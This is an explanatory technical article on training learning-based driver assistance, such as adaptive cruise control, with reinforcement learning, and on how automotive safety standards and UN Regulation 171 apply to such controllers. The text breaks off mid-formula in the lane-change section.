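# Safe reinforcement learning in automotive control: safety requirements for learning-based driver assistance and how they are verified

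## What is learning-based driver assistance, and why is training it a safety problem?

Driver assistance functions steer, brake or accelerate a vehicle while the human driver stays responsible and must keep watching the road. Adaptive cruise control, for example, holds a chosen distance to the car in front. Engineers have traditionally written the control rules by hand. In learning-based driver assistance, a training procedure produces some or all of them. One such procedure is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a controller acts, receives a score for the result, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that scored well. RL can find good driving behaviour that no engineer wrote down, but it does so by trying actions, some of which would injure people on a real road.

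### The adaptive cruise control loop

Adaptive cruise control uses the gap to the vehicle in front, the relative speed of the two vehicles, and the car's own speed. From these it computes a single acceleration command, positive or negative, which the motor and brakes carry out. It repeats the calculation with new measurements many times a second, at a rate that varies between designs. With a step of a tenth of a second, which is convenient for worked examples, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers three metres in each step.

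The driver usually chooses a headway time, which is the gap divided by the car's own speed. At 30 m/s, a gap of 45 metres is a headway time of 1.5 seconds. A simple hand-written controller commands an acceleration proportional to the error in the gap, plus a term proportional to the relative speed. An engineer can use that formula to calculate how the car will respond when the one ahead brakes. A learned controller can take the same inputs and give the same kind of output, but it replaces the formula with a neural network, and nobody can tell how the network will behave by reading its parameters.

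*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) counts car following among the early and relatively simple uses of RL in driving, because a few numbers often describe the situation well enough. Designs differ mainly in whether the policy outputs a continuous acceleration, an acceleration chosen from a short list, or a target speed.

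### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into six levels. The table summarizes *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a one-page chart from the public-education campaign PAVE.

| SAE level | What the feature does | Who is driving | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | The human | Automatic emergency braking |
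| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | The human, supervising constantly | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | The human, supervising constantly | Adaptive cruise control with lane centring |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | The feature, until it asks the human to take over | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions and never requires a takeover | The feature | Local driverless taxi |
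| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | The feature | A driverless taxi without Level 4's limits |

The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person is driving whenever the feature is on, even with both feet off the pedals. From Level 3, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task while it is active. SAE uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1 and calls Level 2 "partial driving automation", but the person's job is the same in both, and people commonly call both driver assistance.

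A driver cannot change a feature's automation level by behaving differently. Under SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), roles depend on the feature's design, so a person who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control engaged still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The level applies to the feature in use rather than the car, so a car may move between levels during one trip. SAE International's *Automated driving*, an older summary, describes the levels as "technical rather than legal". They define roles, while regulators and courts determine legal duties.

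A supervising driver provides a second safeguard for an assistance function, but reacts slowly. If the gap is closing at 10 m/s, it shrinks by 15 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver might need to notice and brake. More driving is coming to depend on this supervision. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the German trade publication Autohaus, reports that Mercedes and BMW have stepped back from Level 3 for now while assistance functions take on more tasks.

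### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

At each step the learner receives a *state*, here the gap, relative speed and own speed, and chooses an *action*, here an acceleration. It then receives a new state and a *reward*, a number that scores what happened. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts it to maximize the total reward over time. Li and colleagues contrast this with imitation learning, in which a policy copies examples from expert drivers.

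A designer has to write the reward down. For following at a headway time of 1.5 seconds, an illustrative version (no manufacturer's) could be:

r = −((d − 1.5v) / 10)² − 0.1a² − 100c

Here d is the gap in metres, v the car's own speed in metres per second, a the commanded acceleration, and c equals 1 if the cars collide and 0 otherwise. The first term penalises a gap that is too short or too long, the second penalises harsh acceleration and braking, and the third penalises a crash. At 30 m/s, with a gap of 45 metres and no acceleration, the reward is zero, its highest possible value. With a gap of 60 metres and an acceleration of 1 m/s², the reward is −2.35.

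Actions have delayed consequences, so the learner maximises a *return*, the sum of present and future rewards, in which each later reward counts for a little less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, affects safety because it sets how much future penalties count. Suppose a crash with a penalty of 100 lies fifty steps, or five seconds, ahead. With γ = 0.99, the penalty counts as about 61 now. With γ = 0.9, it counts as about 0.5, roughly the penalty for being seven metres off the target gap for a single step. A designer who chooses 0.9 therefore gives a crash five seconds away almost no weight, perhaps without noticing.

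The learner also needs *exploration*, since it cannot discover a better action without trying it. Fraunhofer's *A quick look at safe reinforcement learning* explains that the usual strategies occasionally pick a random action, even one that is clearly unsafe in the situation. If 5% of actions are random and the loop runs ten times a second, the learner takes a random action every two seconds on average. Most would go unnoticed, since a random acceleration of 2 m/s² lasting one step changes the speed by only 0.2 m/s. Random actions become dangerous when there is already little margin for error. A half-trained policy is also dangerous because it can choose several poor actions in a row, even without randomness.

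### Why an untried crash carries no warning

It is tempting to think that the term −100c takes care of collisions. It does so only after collisions have happened. Q-learning, a standard RL method, shows why. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s, and after each step it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and α sets the size of the correction. The estimates are like a large table that starts filled with zeros. Each update changes only the entry for the state the learner was in and the action it took there. The crash penalty in the designer's reward enters the table only on a step where c equals 1.

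Until then the learner relies on the gap term, which is a poor guide to danger. At 30 m/s the target gap is 45 metres, so gaps of 1 metre and 89 metres both miss it by 44 metres and earn the same penalty of 19.4, although the first is nearly a collision. The learner's estimates also start at zero, and no reward in this example is above zero. Any untried action, including accelerating towards the car in front, therefore looks at least as good as every action the learner has tried.

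One crash does not fix this either. Suppose a car is half a metre behind another and closing at 10 m/s, so it will hit the other car within the next step whatever it does. If the learner holds its speed and crashes, then with α = 0.1 (and leaving the smaller terms aside) that entry moves from 0 to −10, a tenth of the true penalty. The penalty does not yet reach the entry for the step before, because that entry is updated using the *best* value in the next state, and braking there is untried and still valued at zero. The learner has to crash with every available action before the penalty spreads back even one step, a tenth of a second. It then has to spread back further, because a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 metres to shed 10 m/s of closing speed, and a car holding its speed passes that point almost six steps before it is half a metre away.

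Practical systems learn faster than this table. A neural network generalises from one gap to similar gaps, and methods that score whole trajectories spread the penalty for a crash over all the steps that led to it. These systems still need to experience crashes or a substitute supplied by the designer, such as a much heavier penalty for short gaps than for long ones. The substitute helps only as far as the designer's guess about danger is right, and the learner must still visit short gaps to receive the penalty.

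### Safe training and a safe result

People tend to confuse the safety of training with the safety of the trained policy. Training is safe if nobody comes to harm while the controller learns, whereas the trained policy is safe if the controller behaves acceptably once learning has stopped and customers are using it.

Keeping people safe during training does not ensure that the trained policy is safe, or the reverse. A policy can crash ten thousand times in a simulator without hurting anyone and still behave dangerously in a situation the simulator never produced. A careful test driver can brake in time whenever a learning car misbehaves, but the resulting policy may still drive badly or even rely on the driver to intervene. Fraunhofer makes a similar distinction between methods. *Safe exploration* changes how the learner tries actions so that it avoids unsafe ones during training. *Safe optimisation*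 builds safety into what the policy is optimised for, for instance through constraints, but it does not necessarily protect anyone during training. Such methods often assume that the learner will enter unsafe states before it learns to avoid them.

### Where the learning takes place

Exploration in simulation injures no one. Simulation can also supply the large amount of experience that RL can need when the learner gathers its own. *Building the driver of the future* (Haq, 2026) puts the capacity of General Motors' simulator at roughly 100 years of human driving a day. Haq, who heads vehicle autonomy at GM, adds that even the most advanced simulators cannot replicate all the complexity of real driving. A policy trained in simulation can therefore learn behavior that is unsafe on the road. For example, if simulated cars brake more gently than real ones, the policy will learn to follow too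 closely. Ali, in *GM's path to full autonomy*, says that for this reason GM continuously compares simulated performance with real-world data.

Training on a test track exposes the learner to real tyres, brakes and sensor noise. The track is closed to the public, and engineers can replace the car in front with a soft target. Exploration can still injure the people in the vehicle and the staff nearby, and every crash damages equipment and delays training, so the learner gets far fewer attempts than in simulation.

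Exploration on public roads can injure anyone, including people who never agreed to take part. Supervised road testing also puts an unfinished system in traffic, but it is a different activity. GM tests its next system on public roads with human supervision and feeds the data back into the driving model, but nothing in GM's description suggests that the cars try random actions.

Recorded fleet data allow *offline* RL, in which the learner improves a policy from a fixed set of past drives and takes no new actions, so exploration cannot hurt anyone. Li and colleagues warn that the new policy will favour actions the recorded drivers seldom took, for which the estimates of return are least reliable. Crashes are also scarce in such logs. Tesla puts the average US driver at 660,164 miles per major collision, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), so a log of 100,000 ordinary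 miles would probably contain none. A learner trained on that log would have no crashes to learn from and could not encounter one through exploration.

Unsafe exploration in the strict sense can thus injure people on a track or a public road. Fleet learning somewhat resembles exploration, because a company retrains a policy on fleet data, sends it to customers' cars, and then collects data on how it behaves. The cars don't act at random, but the new policy is driving in ordinary traffic at scale for the first time, with customers supervising it.

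### What carmakers have put on sale

Tesla has made some of the most direct statements about RL in a product on sale. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and controls speed under constant human supervision, which fits Level 2 despite the name. In its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), a report to investors, Tesla said it had upgraded the RL stage of training for version 14.3, launched in April 2026, to handle rare "long-tail" cases better. According to the release notes, reprinted in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), Tesla focused RL on harder examples to improve the handling of small animals and added rewards for "better proactive safety". The notes also state that, for traffic lights at complex intersections, Tesla used hard examples from its customer fleet. Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026) shows the same RL entry in the notes for version 14.3.8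 in late August.

The word "stage" suggests that RL refines a network already trained to drive by other methods, which is a much milder use of RL than learning from random actions. The system is still widely deployed. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions, including one-off purchases, and describes a "lite" build that distils the driving behaviour of the version 14 series for cars with older computers.

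Outsiders cannot tell what RL contributed to safety. Tesla claims that cars with FSD engaged travel about nine times as many miles per major collision as the average US driver, and about three times as many as Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. No independent auditor has checked the figures, and neither comparison isolates the effect of RL. For version 15, which began rolling out in November 2026, Tesla credits a new vision encoder with a 25-fold improvement in "critical interventions", but does not define the term or give the baseline.

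Rivian, a US maker of electric vehicles, says in its account of a December 2025 event that RL distils better driving strategies into its onboard models, and that its Large Driving Model is already improving second-generation vehicles. It does not say whether the version in those vehicles was trained with RL. WardsAuto identifies the method as Group-Relative Policy Optimization, which generates several candidate trajectories for the same situation, scores them, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The learning appears to happen away from the road. Tech Brew (2025) quotes chief executive RJ Scaringe as saying that Rivian uses events from its fleet to train the large model offline before distilling it into the vehicle. At GM, Haq describes fleet data, simulation and foundation models but does not mention RL.

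These statements from Tesla and Rivian omit the details that matter most for safety: the reward function, how often the policy crashed in training, and a description of any separate check on the policy's commands. Other carmakers and suppliers may publish more.

Research groups disclose more about how their systems work, but those systems are not on sale. Fraunhofer IIS's *AI framework for autonomous systems* describes a demonstration driving assistant trained in simulation. One of its methods, SafeDQN, trains two networks side by side, one to estimate how useful an action is and the other to learn from mistakes how risky it is. Another, SafeVIPER, trains a neural policy to overtake on a motorway while keeping a safe distance, then extracts a decision tree that imitates the policy. The researchers write the tree, the motion of the vehicles and the definition of an accident as logical formulas,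 and a solver searches for any case in which the tree leads to an accident. If there is none, they have proved that the tree avoids accidents, but the proof applies to real traffic only to the extent that vehicles move as the formulas assume.

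## Which safety standards apply, and what does each ask of a learned controller?

Safety standards for road vehicles divide failures by cause, so more than one applies to a learned controller. For example, a car on adaptive cruise control could hit the vehicle in front because a memory fault corrupts the acceleration command, because the radar fails to detect a low trailer even though every part is working as designed, or because the policy learned to follow in a simulator whose cars brake too gently.

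| Standard | Failures it covers | Cruise control example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (functional safety) | Electrical and electronic systems malfunction | A memory fault turns a braking command into acceleration |
| ISO 21448 (safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF) | The function works as built but cannot cope with the situation | The radar overlooks a low trailer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (safety and AI) | An AI system makes an error, through a malfunction or an inadequacy | The policy follows too closely because simulated cars braked gently |

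The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes all three but does not enforce them. Carmakers follow them by choice, under contract, or because a regulator expects it. ISO 26262 and PAS 8800 apply to systems in series production vehicles, so a prototype that explores on a test track falls outside both. Both focus far more on whether the trained policy is safe than on how to train it safely.

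ISO sells these documents, so readers who haven't bought them depend on buyers' accounts for most of what the clauses require. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as PAS 8800, costs 227 Swiss francs, and its free preview stops after the contents list and introduction. ISO 21448 has a public abstract.

### ISO 26262: from a hazard to a grade

Work under ISO 26262 begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. A team lists what the function could do wrong, pairs each malfunction with a driving situation, and gives each pair three ratings. *Severity* is how badly people could be hurt. *Exposure* is how often the situation arises. *Controllability* is how likely the driver or other people are to prevent the harm.

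| Rating | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of drivers avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year, or under 1% of driving time | At least 90% avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Monthly or more, or 1–10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% avoid harm |
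| 4 | (not used) | Almost every drive, or over 10% of driving time | (not used) |

A lookup table converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). This is equivalent to adding the ratings, where a total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the most demanding level. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management. No ASIL is needed if any single rating is zero, for example because nobody could be hurt.

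Suppose a car is following another at 30 m/s with a gap of 45 metres when the car in front brakes at 5 m/s². Because of a fault, the cruise control accelerates at 2 m/s² until the driver brakes at 8 m/s². A driver who brakes in just under two seconds avoids the crash, but one who takes 2.5 seconds hits the other car at a closing speed of about 13 m/s, or 47 km/h.

For example, severity might be rated 3 because such a crash could kill, and exposure 3 because most drivers meet hard braking about once a month. Controllability is 2 if at least 90% of supervising drivers would brake in time. These ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. If fewer than 90% would brake in time, the grade rises to ASIL C. A carmaker would need evidence for each rating, and two competent teams could reach different grades.

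The team then writes a safety goal, such as "the function shall not accelerate towards a braking vehicle". The requirements derived from the goal inherit its ASIL, although engineers can sometimes divide a requirement between components, such as a policy and a safety layer. The ASIL depends on the hazard and is the same whether the controller is a hand-written formula or a neural network.

### Where a neural network does not fit

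ISO 26262 relies on careful development to keep software errors rare, and a higher ASIL calls for stricter methods. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 such methods in the software part of the standard. An RL policy starts from a reward, but many of these methods assume that engineers start from a complete written specification, refine it into a design and then code, and check every step against the one before.

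| Software practice | Hand-written controller | Neural network policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving tests from requirements | Each rule in the specification suggests a test and its correct result | The reward does not state the correct acceleration for a given state |
| Tracing code to requirements | An engineer can point to the line that meets a requirement | No single parameter corresponds to a requirement |
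| Inspection and walkthrough | A reviewer can follow the formula | A reviewer sees thousands of numbers or more |
| Measuring code coverage | An unexecuted branch reveals untested behaviour | One input may execute nearly every line and reveal little |

Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the methods would still apply, counting "highly recommended" ones double. If the software is readable but has no specification, about half of the verification methods, which include inspection, and half of the testing methods still apply. If the software has a specification but can't be interpreted, 97% of the testing methods apply but only 26% of the verification methods.

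Their main example is recognising pedestrians, which nobody can fully define in rules. Cruise control is easier to specify, because engineers can write down a minimum gap. A learned cruise controller is therefore closer to the case where there is a specification but no readable implementation, so testing still applies but most other checks do not. The specification is only partial, because a minimum gap rules out some outcomes but doesn't determine the right acceleration. The percentages also reflect the two researchers' own judgement of each method for supervised learning, and they predate the current edition of December 2018.

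ISO 26262 still applies in full to much of the product, including the processor, its memory and the conventional code around the network. For a learned estimator of battery charge, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies PAS 8800 to the AI system and its models, and ISO 26262 to the rest. Part of the appeal of a hand-written safety layer is that it would come under ISO 26262.

### ISO 21448: failures without a fault

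ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, a draft for the next edition of ISO 26262, explicitly excludes a system's nominal performance, meaning how well it works when nothing has broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers the hazards that can arise in that case. It attributes them to "functional insufficiencies", where either the specification is inadequate or the implementation performs too poorly. The standard applies to driving automation from Level 1 upwards, so it includes adaptive cruise control.

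An insufficiency can stay hidden until a *triggering condition* exposes it. Suppose the other cars in a simulator never brake harder than 4 m/s², while the learner's car responds after half a second and can brake at 8 m/s². At 30 m/s, a gap of slightly more than one metre is enough to avoid every crash. If a real car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the learner's car needs a gap of 15 metres. A policy that settles on a ten-metre gap would never crash in the simulator but would hit a real car that braked that hard. The short gap is the insufficiency, and hard braking by the car in front is the triggering condition.

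ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the function handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car ahead slows gently, and tests show that the policy copes | The car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², and tests show that the policy crashes |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered an odd combination of traffic and weather, but the policy happens to cope | Nobody has considered an unusual trailer that the radar overlooks |

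Engineers deal with known unsafe scenarios by improving the function or restricting where it operates. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road testing, and then treat those the same way. They cannot show that none remain, and the standard requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable.

An RL policy complicates this work because retraining can change its behaviour in any scenario. The parameters that engineers adjust to handle hard braking also determine how the car behaves in light traffic, so scenarios known to be safe need testing again after retraining.

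ISO 21448 has no ASILs. A team instead sets an acceptance criterion, which Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, write as a product:

A = R × P(event) × P(not controlled) × P(severe harm)

R is the rate of hazardous behaviour. The probabilities are, in order, that the behaviour leads to a critical event, that nobody brings the event under control, and that severe harm follows. Each is conditional on the one before.

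Suppose the team accepts one severe injury in 100 million hours. Suppose also that 5% of wrong accelerations happen with a car close ahead, that drivers fail to prevent a crash in 10% of those cases, and that 10% of the crashes injure someone severely. The policy may then accelerate wrongly at most once in 50,000 hours. To show this with 95% confidence by driving alone, the team would need about 150,000 hours without a wrong acceleration. These inputs are invented, and drivers' ability to prevent the crash is especially hard to measure. Hess and colleagues point out that repeatedly refining the specification, as ISO 21448 prescribes, cannot ensure that engineers find every triggering condition.

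### The lifecycle in PAS 8800

PAS 8800 adapts the two older standards to AI, tailoring ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extending ISO 21448 for its inadequacies. "PAS" stands for Publicly Available Specification, a less settled kind of document than an International Standard. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the most detailed free account of PAS 8800's requirements and applies them to a network that recognises stop signs.

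PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. The vehicle team does that under the older standards and passes safety requirements to the AI team. In Hawkins's example, an analysis of how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles leads to a requirement to detect signs correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The AI team turns this and two related requirements into a minimum score it can calculate for a network, a mean average precision of 0.90.

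The AI team must also define the *input space*, the range of inputs and surroundings that the system has to handle. For a cruise controller, this could include speeds up to 40 m/s, wet roads and hard braking ahead. If the policy meets its requirements only on dry roads, the AI team must tell the vehicle team, which might switch the function off in rain. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that weaknesses found in use also feed into the requirements, so new ones can be added after the car goes on sale.

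PAS 8800 calls for a managed lifecycle for datasets, including an analysis of how gaps in the data could cause a safety failure. Hawkins's example uses about 52,000 images from German roads. Too few show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic images and checks a random sample of them.

During design, engineers must justify their choice of AI type, take enough measures to meet the requirements, and reduce the risk from errors that remain. They must also argue that the chosen measures work. A safety layer that corrects a policy's actions would be one such measure. Engineers must also assess any differences between the computing environment used for development and the one in the car. ISO's August 2024 draft lists distillation, the method Tesla uses to fit its driving network into older cars, among the topics for this step.

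The team verifies AI components by testing them alone and then together. Every test needs a pass/fail criterion, and the test cases have to cover the requirements across the input space. In the stop sign example, people who did not develop the network prepare the verification data and add difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. The team then performs safety validation by checking that the requirements still hold once the AI system is part of the larger vehicle system.

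All this evidence goes into an *assurance argument*, which links the claim that the AI system is safe to the requirements, data and test results behind it. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes the argument in PAS 8800 as an activity that continues throughout the system's life. The clause on operation covers field data, periodic re-evaluation of the argument, and retraining followed by new validation and approval. A carmaker that retrains its policy on fleet data would have to revisit the argument for each release.

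### A reward and a simulator in place of labels

PAS 8800 has little that is specific to RL. Its introduction describes the guidance as open to any AI method, and ISO says the document focuses on machine learning in general without going into particular methods. However, the clause on safety requirements has a part on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with correct answers, and the August 2024 draft also has an argument pattern for it. Neither version's contents list has an equivalent entry for RL.

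The closest PAS 8800 comes to guidance on reinforcement learning (RL) is a set of short passages on whether an AI system pursues what its designers intended. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) lists "reward modelling" among the methods PAS 8800 suggests for this purpose, and connects it with training language models on human or AI feedback. That kind of training is very different from checking a hand-written reward for following distance. The full text of PAS 8800 may mention RL elsewhere, but the contents list doesn't indicate a worked-out method.

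The gap matters because several requirements assume datasets. One requirement in Hawkins's list is to train AI models on a training dataset and evaluate them on a validation dataset. In the stop sign example, a person can mark where the sign is in each image, but nobody can label the correct acceleration for each state in the same way, because a good choice depends on what both cars do next. An RL learner in a simulator also creates its own data, so a cautious policy that rarely visits short gaps between cars leaves few examples of them. Offline RL fits these requirements better because its data are fixed, but recorded drives still do not identify the best action.

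*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to fill the gap by adapting AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety arguments about machine learning. In his stop sign example, co-author Hawkins applies four criteria to data: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The paper applies the same criteria to the simulator and the way training uses it. The simulator's physics must match the real vehicle (accuracy), its inputs must resemble those of the real sensors (relevance), and its scenarios must cover the operating conditions (completeness). Training must revisit important states often enough (balance).

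Three plans then replace the usual datasets. The training plan describes how the learner will gain experience, and the internal test plan describes how developers will check the result. An independent team writes the third, a verification plan that the developers do not see. The developers record the reward function and look for *reward hacking*, where a policy scores well by behaving in a way nobody wanted.

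Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. They set training to begin with 500 episodes.

| Check | Trials | Reached goal in time (at least 60%) | Average steps in unsafe zones (limit 20) | Collisions (limit 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
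| Independent test, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Independent test, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The policy met every target when tests began from random starting points, but it missed two when the independent team concentrated on dangerous starting points near the obstacle. Averaging the results over random starts had hidden this weakness. The team concluded that the developers should revisit their plans.

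The passes are not conclusive. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2% has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could be below 60%. The requirement on unsafe zones sets a limit of 20 steps for every mission, and an average of 15.9 does not rule out missions that exceeded it. The team also checked a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle, but two formulas appear to swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. As printed, they require collisions in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest a misprint, but a similar error in a real project could invalidate a proof.

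The study also assumed that the simulator reproduced the vehicle perfectly, and left physical trials for later. It shows how to organise evidence about an RL policy, but doesn't test whether simulator evidence holds on a road. Its acceptable collision rate of 10% would be far too high for a car.

### The missing route to an ASIL

CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, objects that PAS 8800 does not explain how a machine learning system can achieve an ASIL. *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), by two CARIAD specialists, proposes adding three phases to development: preparing data, training the model and deploying it. Each phase has desired properties, such as robustness, and test methods to check them. More effective methods justify a higher ASIL. This idea comes from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard on which ISO 26262 builds.

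Development teams at Volkswagen already use the proposal, according to CARIAD, and one developer says it revealed gaps in the choice of training data. The post does not show which methods would qualify for which ASIL, and its only supporting testimony comes from within the Volkswagen group.

CARIAD's post mentions no response from ISO, but the introduction to PAS 8800, which ISO published two months before the post, comes closest to one. In it, ISO argues that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for a standard to set detailed requirements that would make the risk acceptable, so each project should build its own assurance argument. The ASIL still comes from the hazard analysis in ISO 26262.

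A programmer with an ASIL B requirement can look up recommended methods for conventional code in ISO 26262. According to CARIAD, a team training a policy has no such list and must persuade an assessor that the methods it chose are good enough. This leaves room for methods suited to RL, but it also means that two assessors may disagree about the same controller.

Applying PAS 8800 requires first turning the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that the older standards do not achieve this for Level 3 systems. Setting such targets is difficult even at Level 1. The cruise control limit of one wrong acceleration in 50,000 hours, for example, depends on three probabilities that a team would have to estimate first.

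### Related documents

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024 by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers AI and functional safety in every industry. As a technical report, it gives guidance and sets no requirements. It sorts AI technologies into classes by how far existing safety standards can deal with them; in Class I, those standards are enough. It also covers using conventional safety functions to guard equipment that AI controls, which is the basic idea of a safety layer. Hess and colleagues note that the report recognises the value of such supervision but does not analyse particular designs. A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to follow it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, on examples of application, became a registered project in May 2024.

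ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving systems (Level 3 and above), so it does not apply directly to cruise control. It was still a draft when PAS 8800 came out and was published in 2025. Its Annex B applies PAS 8800 to automated driving systems. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, gives the annex's working title as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI".

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products that work without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and lists topics the argument should address. Developers choose the technology and test methods. The first edition appeared in 2020 and the third in 2023. Driver assistance is outside the standard's main purpose, but a team could use its list of topics as a checklist for a learned controller.

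### Revisions in late 2026

Several of these standards are being revised. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of ISO 26262 Part 8, as part of work on a third edition. The draft covers supporting processes such as change management and confidence in software tools. The German standards body DIN lists Part 2 at the same draft stage on its *Road vehicles* project page. It lists Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, at the earlier working-draft stage with a new title, "Product development at the item level". A second edition of ISO 21448 was also a working draft in ISO's July 2026 entry.

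PAS 8800 remains available, but ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. The plan for its successor changed during the year. An ISO list from that February included a proposal for a PAS 8800-1 on definitions and concepts. In March, ISO abandoned the proposed second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. On 7 October, it registered two projects for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* covers definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* covers general requirements.

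Part 2 is meant to set requirements that apply to any type of AI, and later parts are meant to refine them for specific methods. Its scope names machine learning as an example but does not mention RL. Work on a separate technical report about applying PAS 8800 to automotive use cases began in June 2026, according to DIN's project entry *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, which does not list the cases. Because the new standards are at an early stage, a team developing an RL cruise controller now has to build its argument from the existing documents and research such as the York method.

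## What do regulators require before and after a car is sold?

ISO standards are voluntary, but carmakers must obey the law wherever they sell cars. Countries differ mainly in who checks a new model before it goes on sale.

### Type approval and self-certification

The EU, the UK and Japan use *type approval*. A manufacturer gives a government authority a sample vehicle and documents describing it, and cannot sell the model until the authority approves it. The US uses *self-certification*, which lets a manufacturer sell vehicles without government approval once it declares that they meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some of them later, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls.

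Two treaties follow the same division. Under the 1958 Agreement, countries draw up UN Regulations and recognise each other's approvals. The US has not joined it but belongs to the 1998 Agreement, which produces Global Technical Regulations. These set common requirements without an approval system, and each country decides whether to put them into national law. WP.29, a forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), votes on both kinds of rule. After the vote, a new UN Regulation takes effect unless a blocking minority of countries objects within six months (European Commission, 2025). A Council decision on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, treats such regulations as binding on the Union.

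ISO standards acquire legal weight differently under type approval and in the US. A type-approval authority wants evidence that a function is safe, and a carmaker that followed ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 has recognised methods and records to show it. In the US, no regulator examines that evidence before sale, so a standard matters mostly when NHTSA is investigating a defect or an injured person's lawyer argues that the carmaker fell short of industry practice. NHTSA can also make a standard mandatory by writing it into a federal rule.

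### UN Regulation 171: the rules for assistance

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), or R171, covers "driver control assistance systems", which steer and control speed together. These systems are Level 2 under the SAE standard, which R171 cites. R171 does not cover adaptive cruise control on its own, but it does cover the same controller when the car combines it with lane centring.

R171 words its requirements in three ways, depending on how firmly a system can meet them.

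| Wording | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "shall" | The system must always comply | The driver can override or switch off the system at any time |
| "shall aim to" | Circumstances may sometimes prevent compliance | The system avoids a collision it has detected, or makes it less severe |
| "shall be designed to" | Tests alone cannot settle the matter, so the authority examines the design | The driver can cope with whatever the system does, including when it fails |

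If a system misses a requirement of the second or third kind, the manufacturer must explain why and show that the system is still free from unreasonable risk. R171 defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable situations. It sets no numerical limit, so the manufacturer has to work out a target, such as the one wrong acceleration in 50,000 hours calculated earlier.

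R171 is also vague about car following. The system has to aim for "appropriate distances" and help the driver follow national rules on headway. For cars and vans, it can meet the headway requirement by displaying the current setting, or by telling the driver at first use that the setting is below two seconds. A system with a 1.5-second headway would therefore meet the requirement if it gave this notice.

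The rule for changing lanes is much more exact. The system must be designed so that a vehicle approaching from behind need not brake harder than 3 m/s² and never comes closer than the distance the assisted car travels in one second. If the assisted car has watched the approaching vehicle for at least a second while moving towards the lane line, the necessary gap is:

gap = v + 0.4Δv + Δv² / 6

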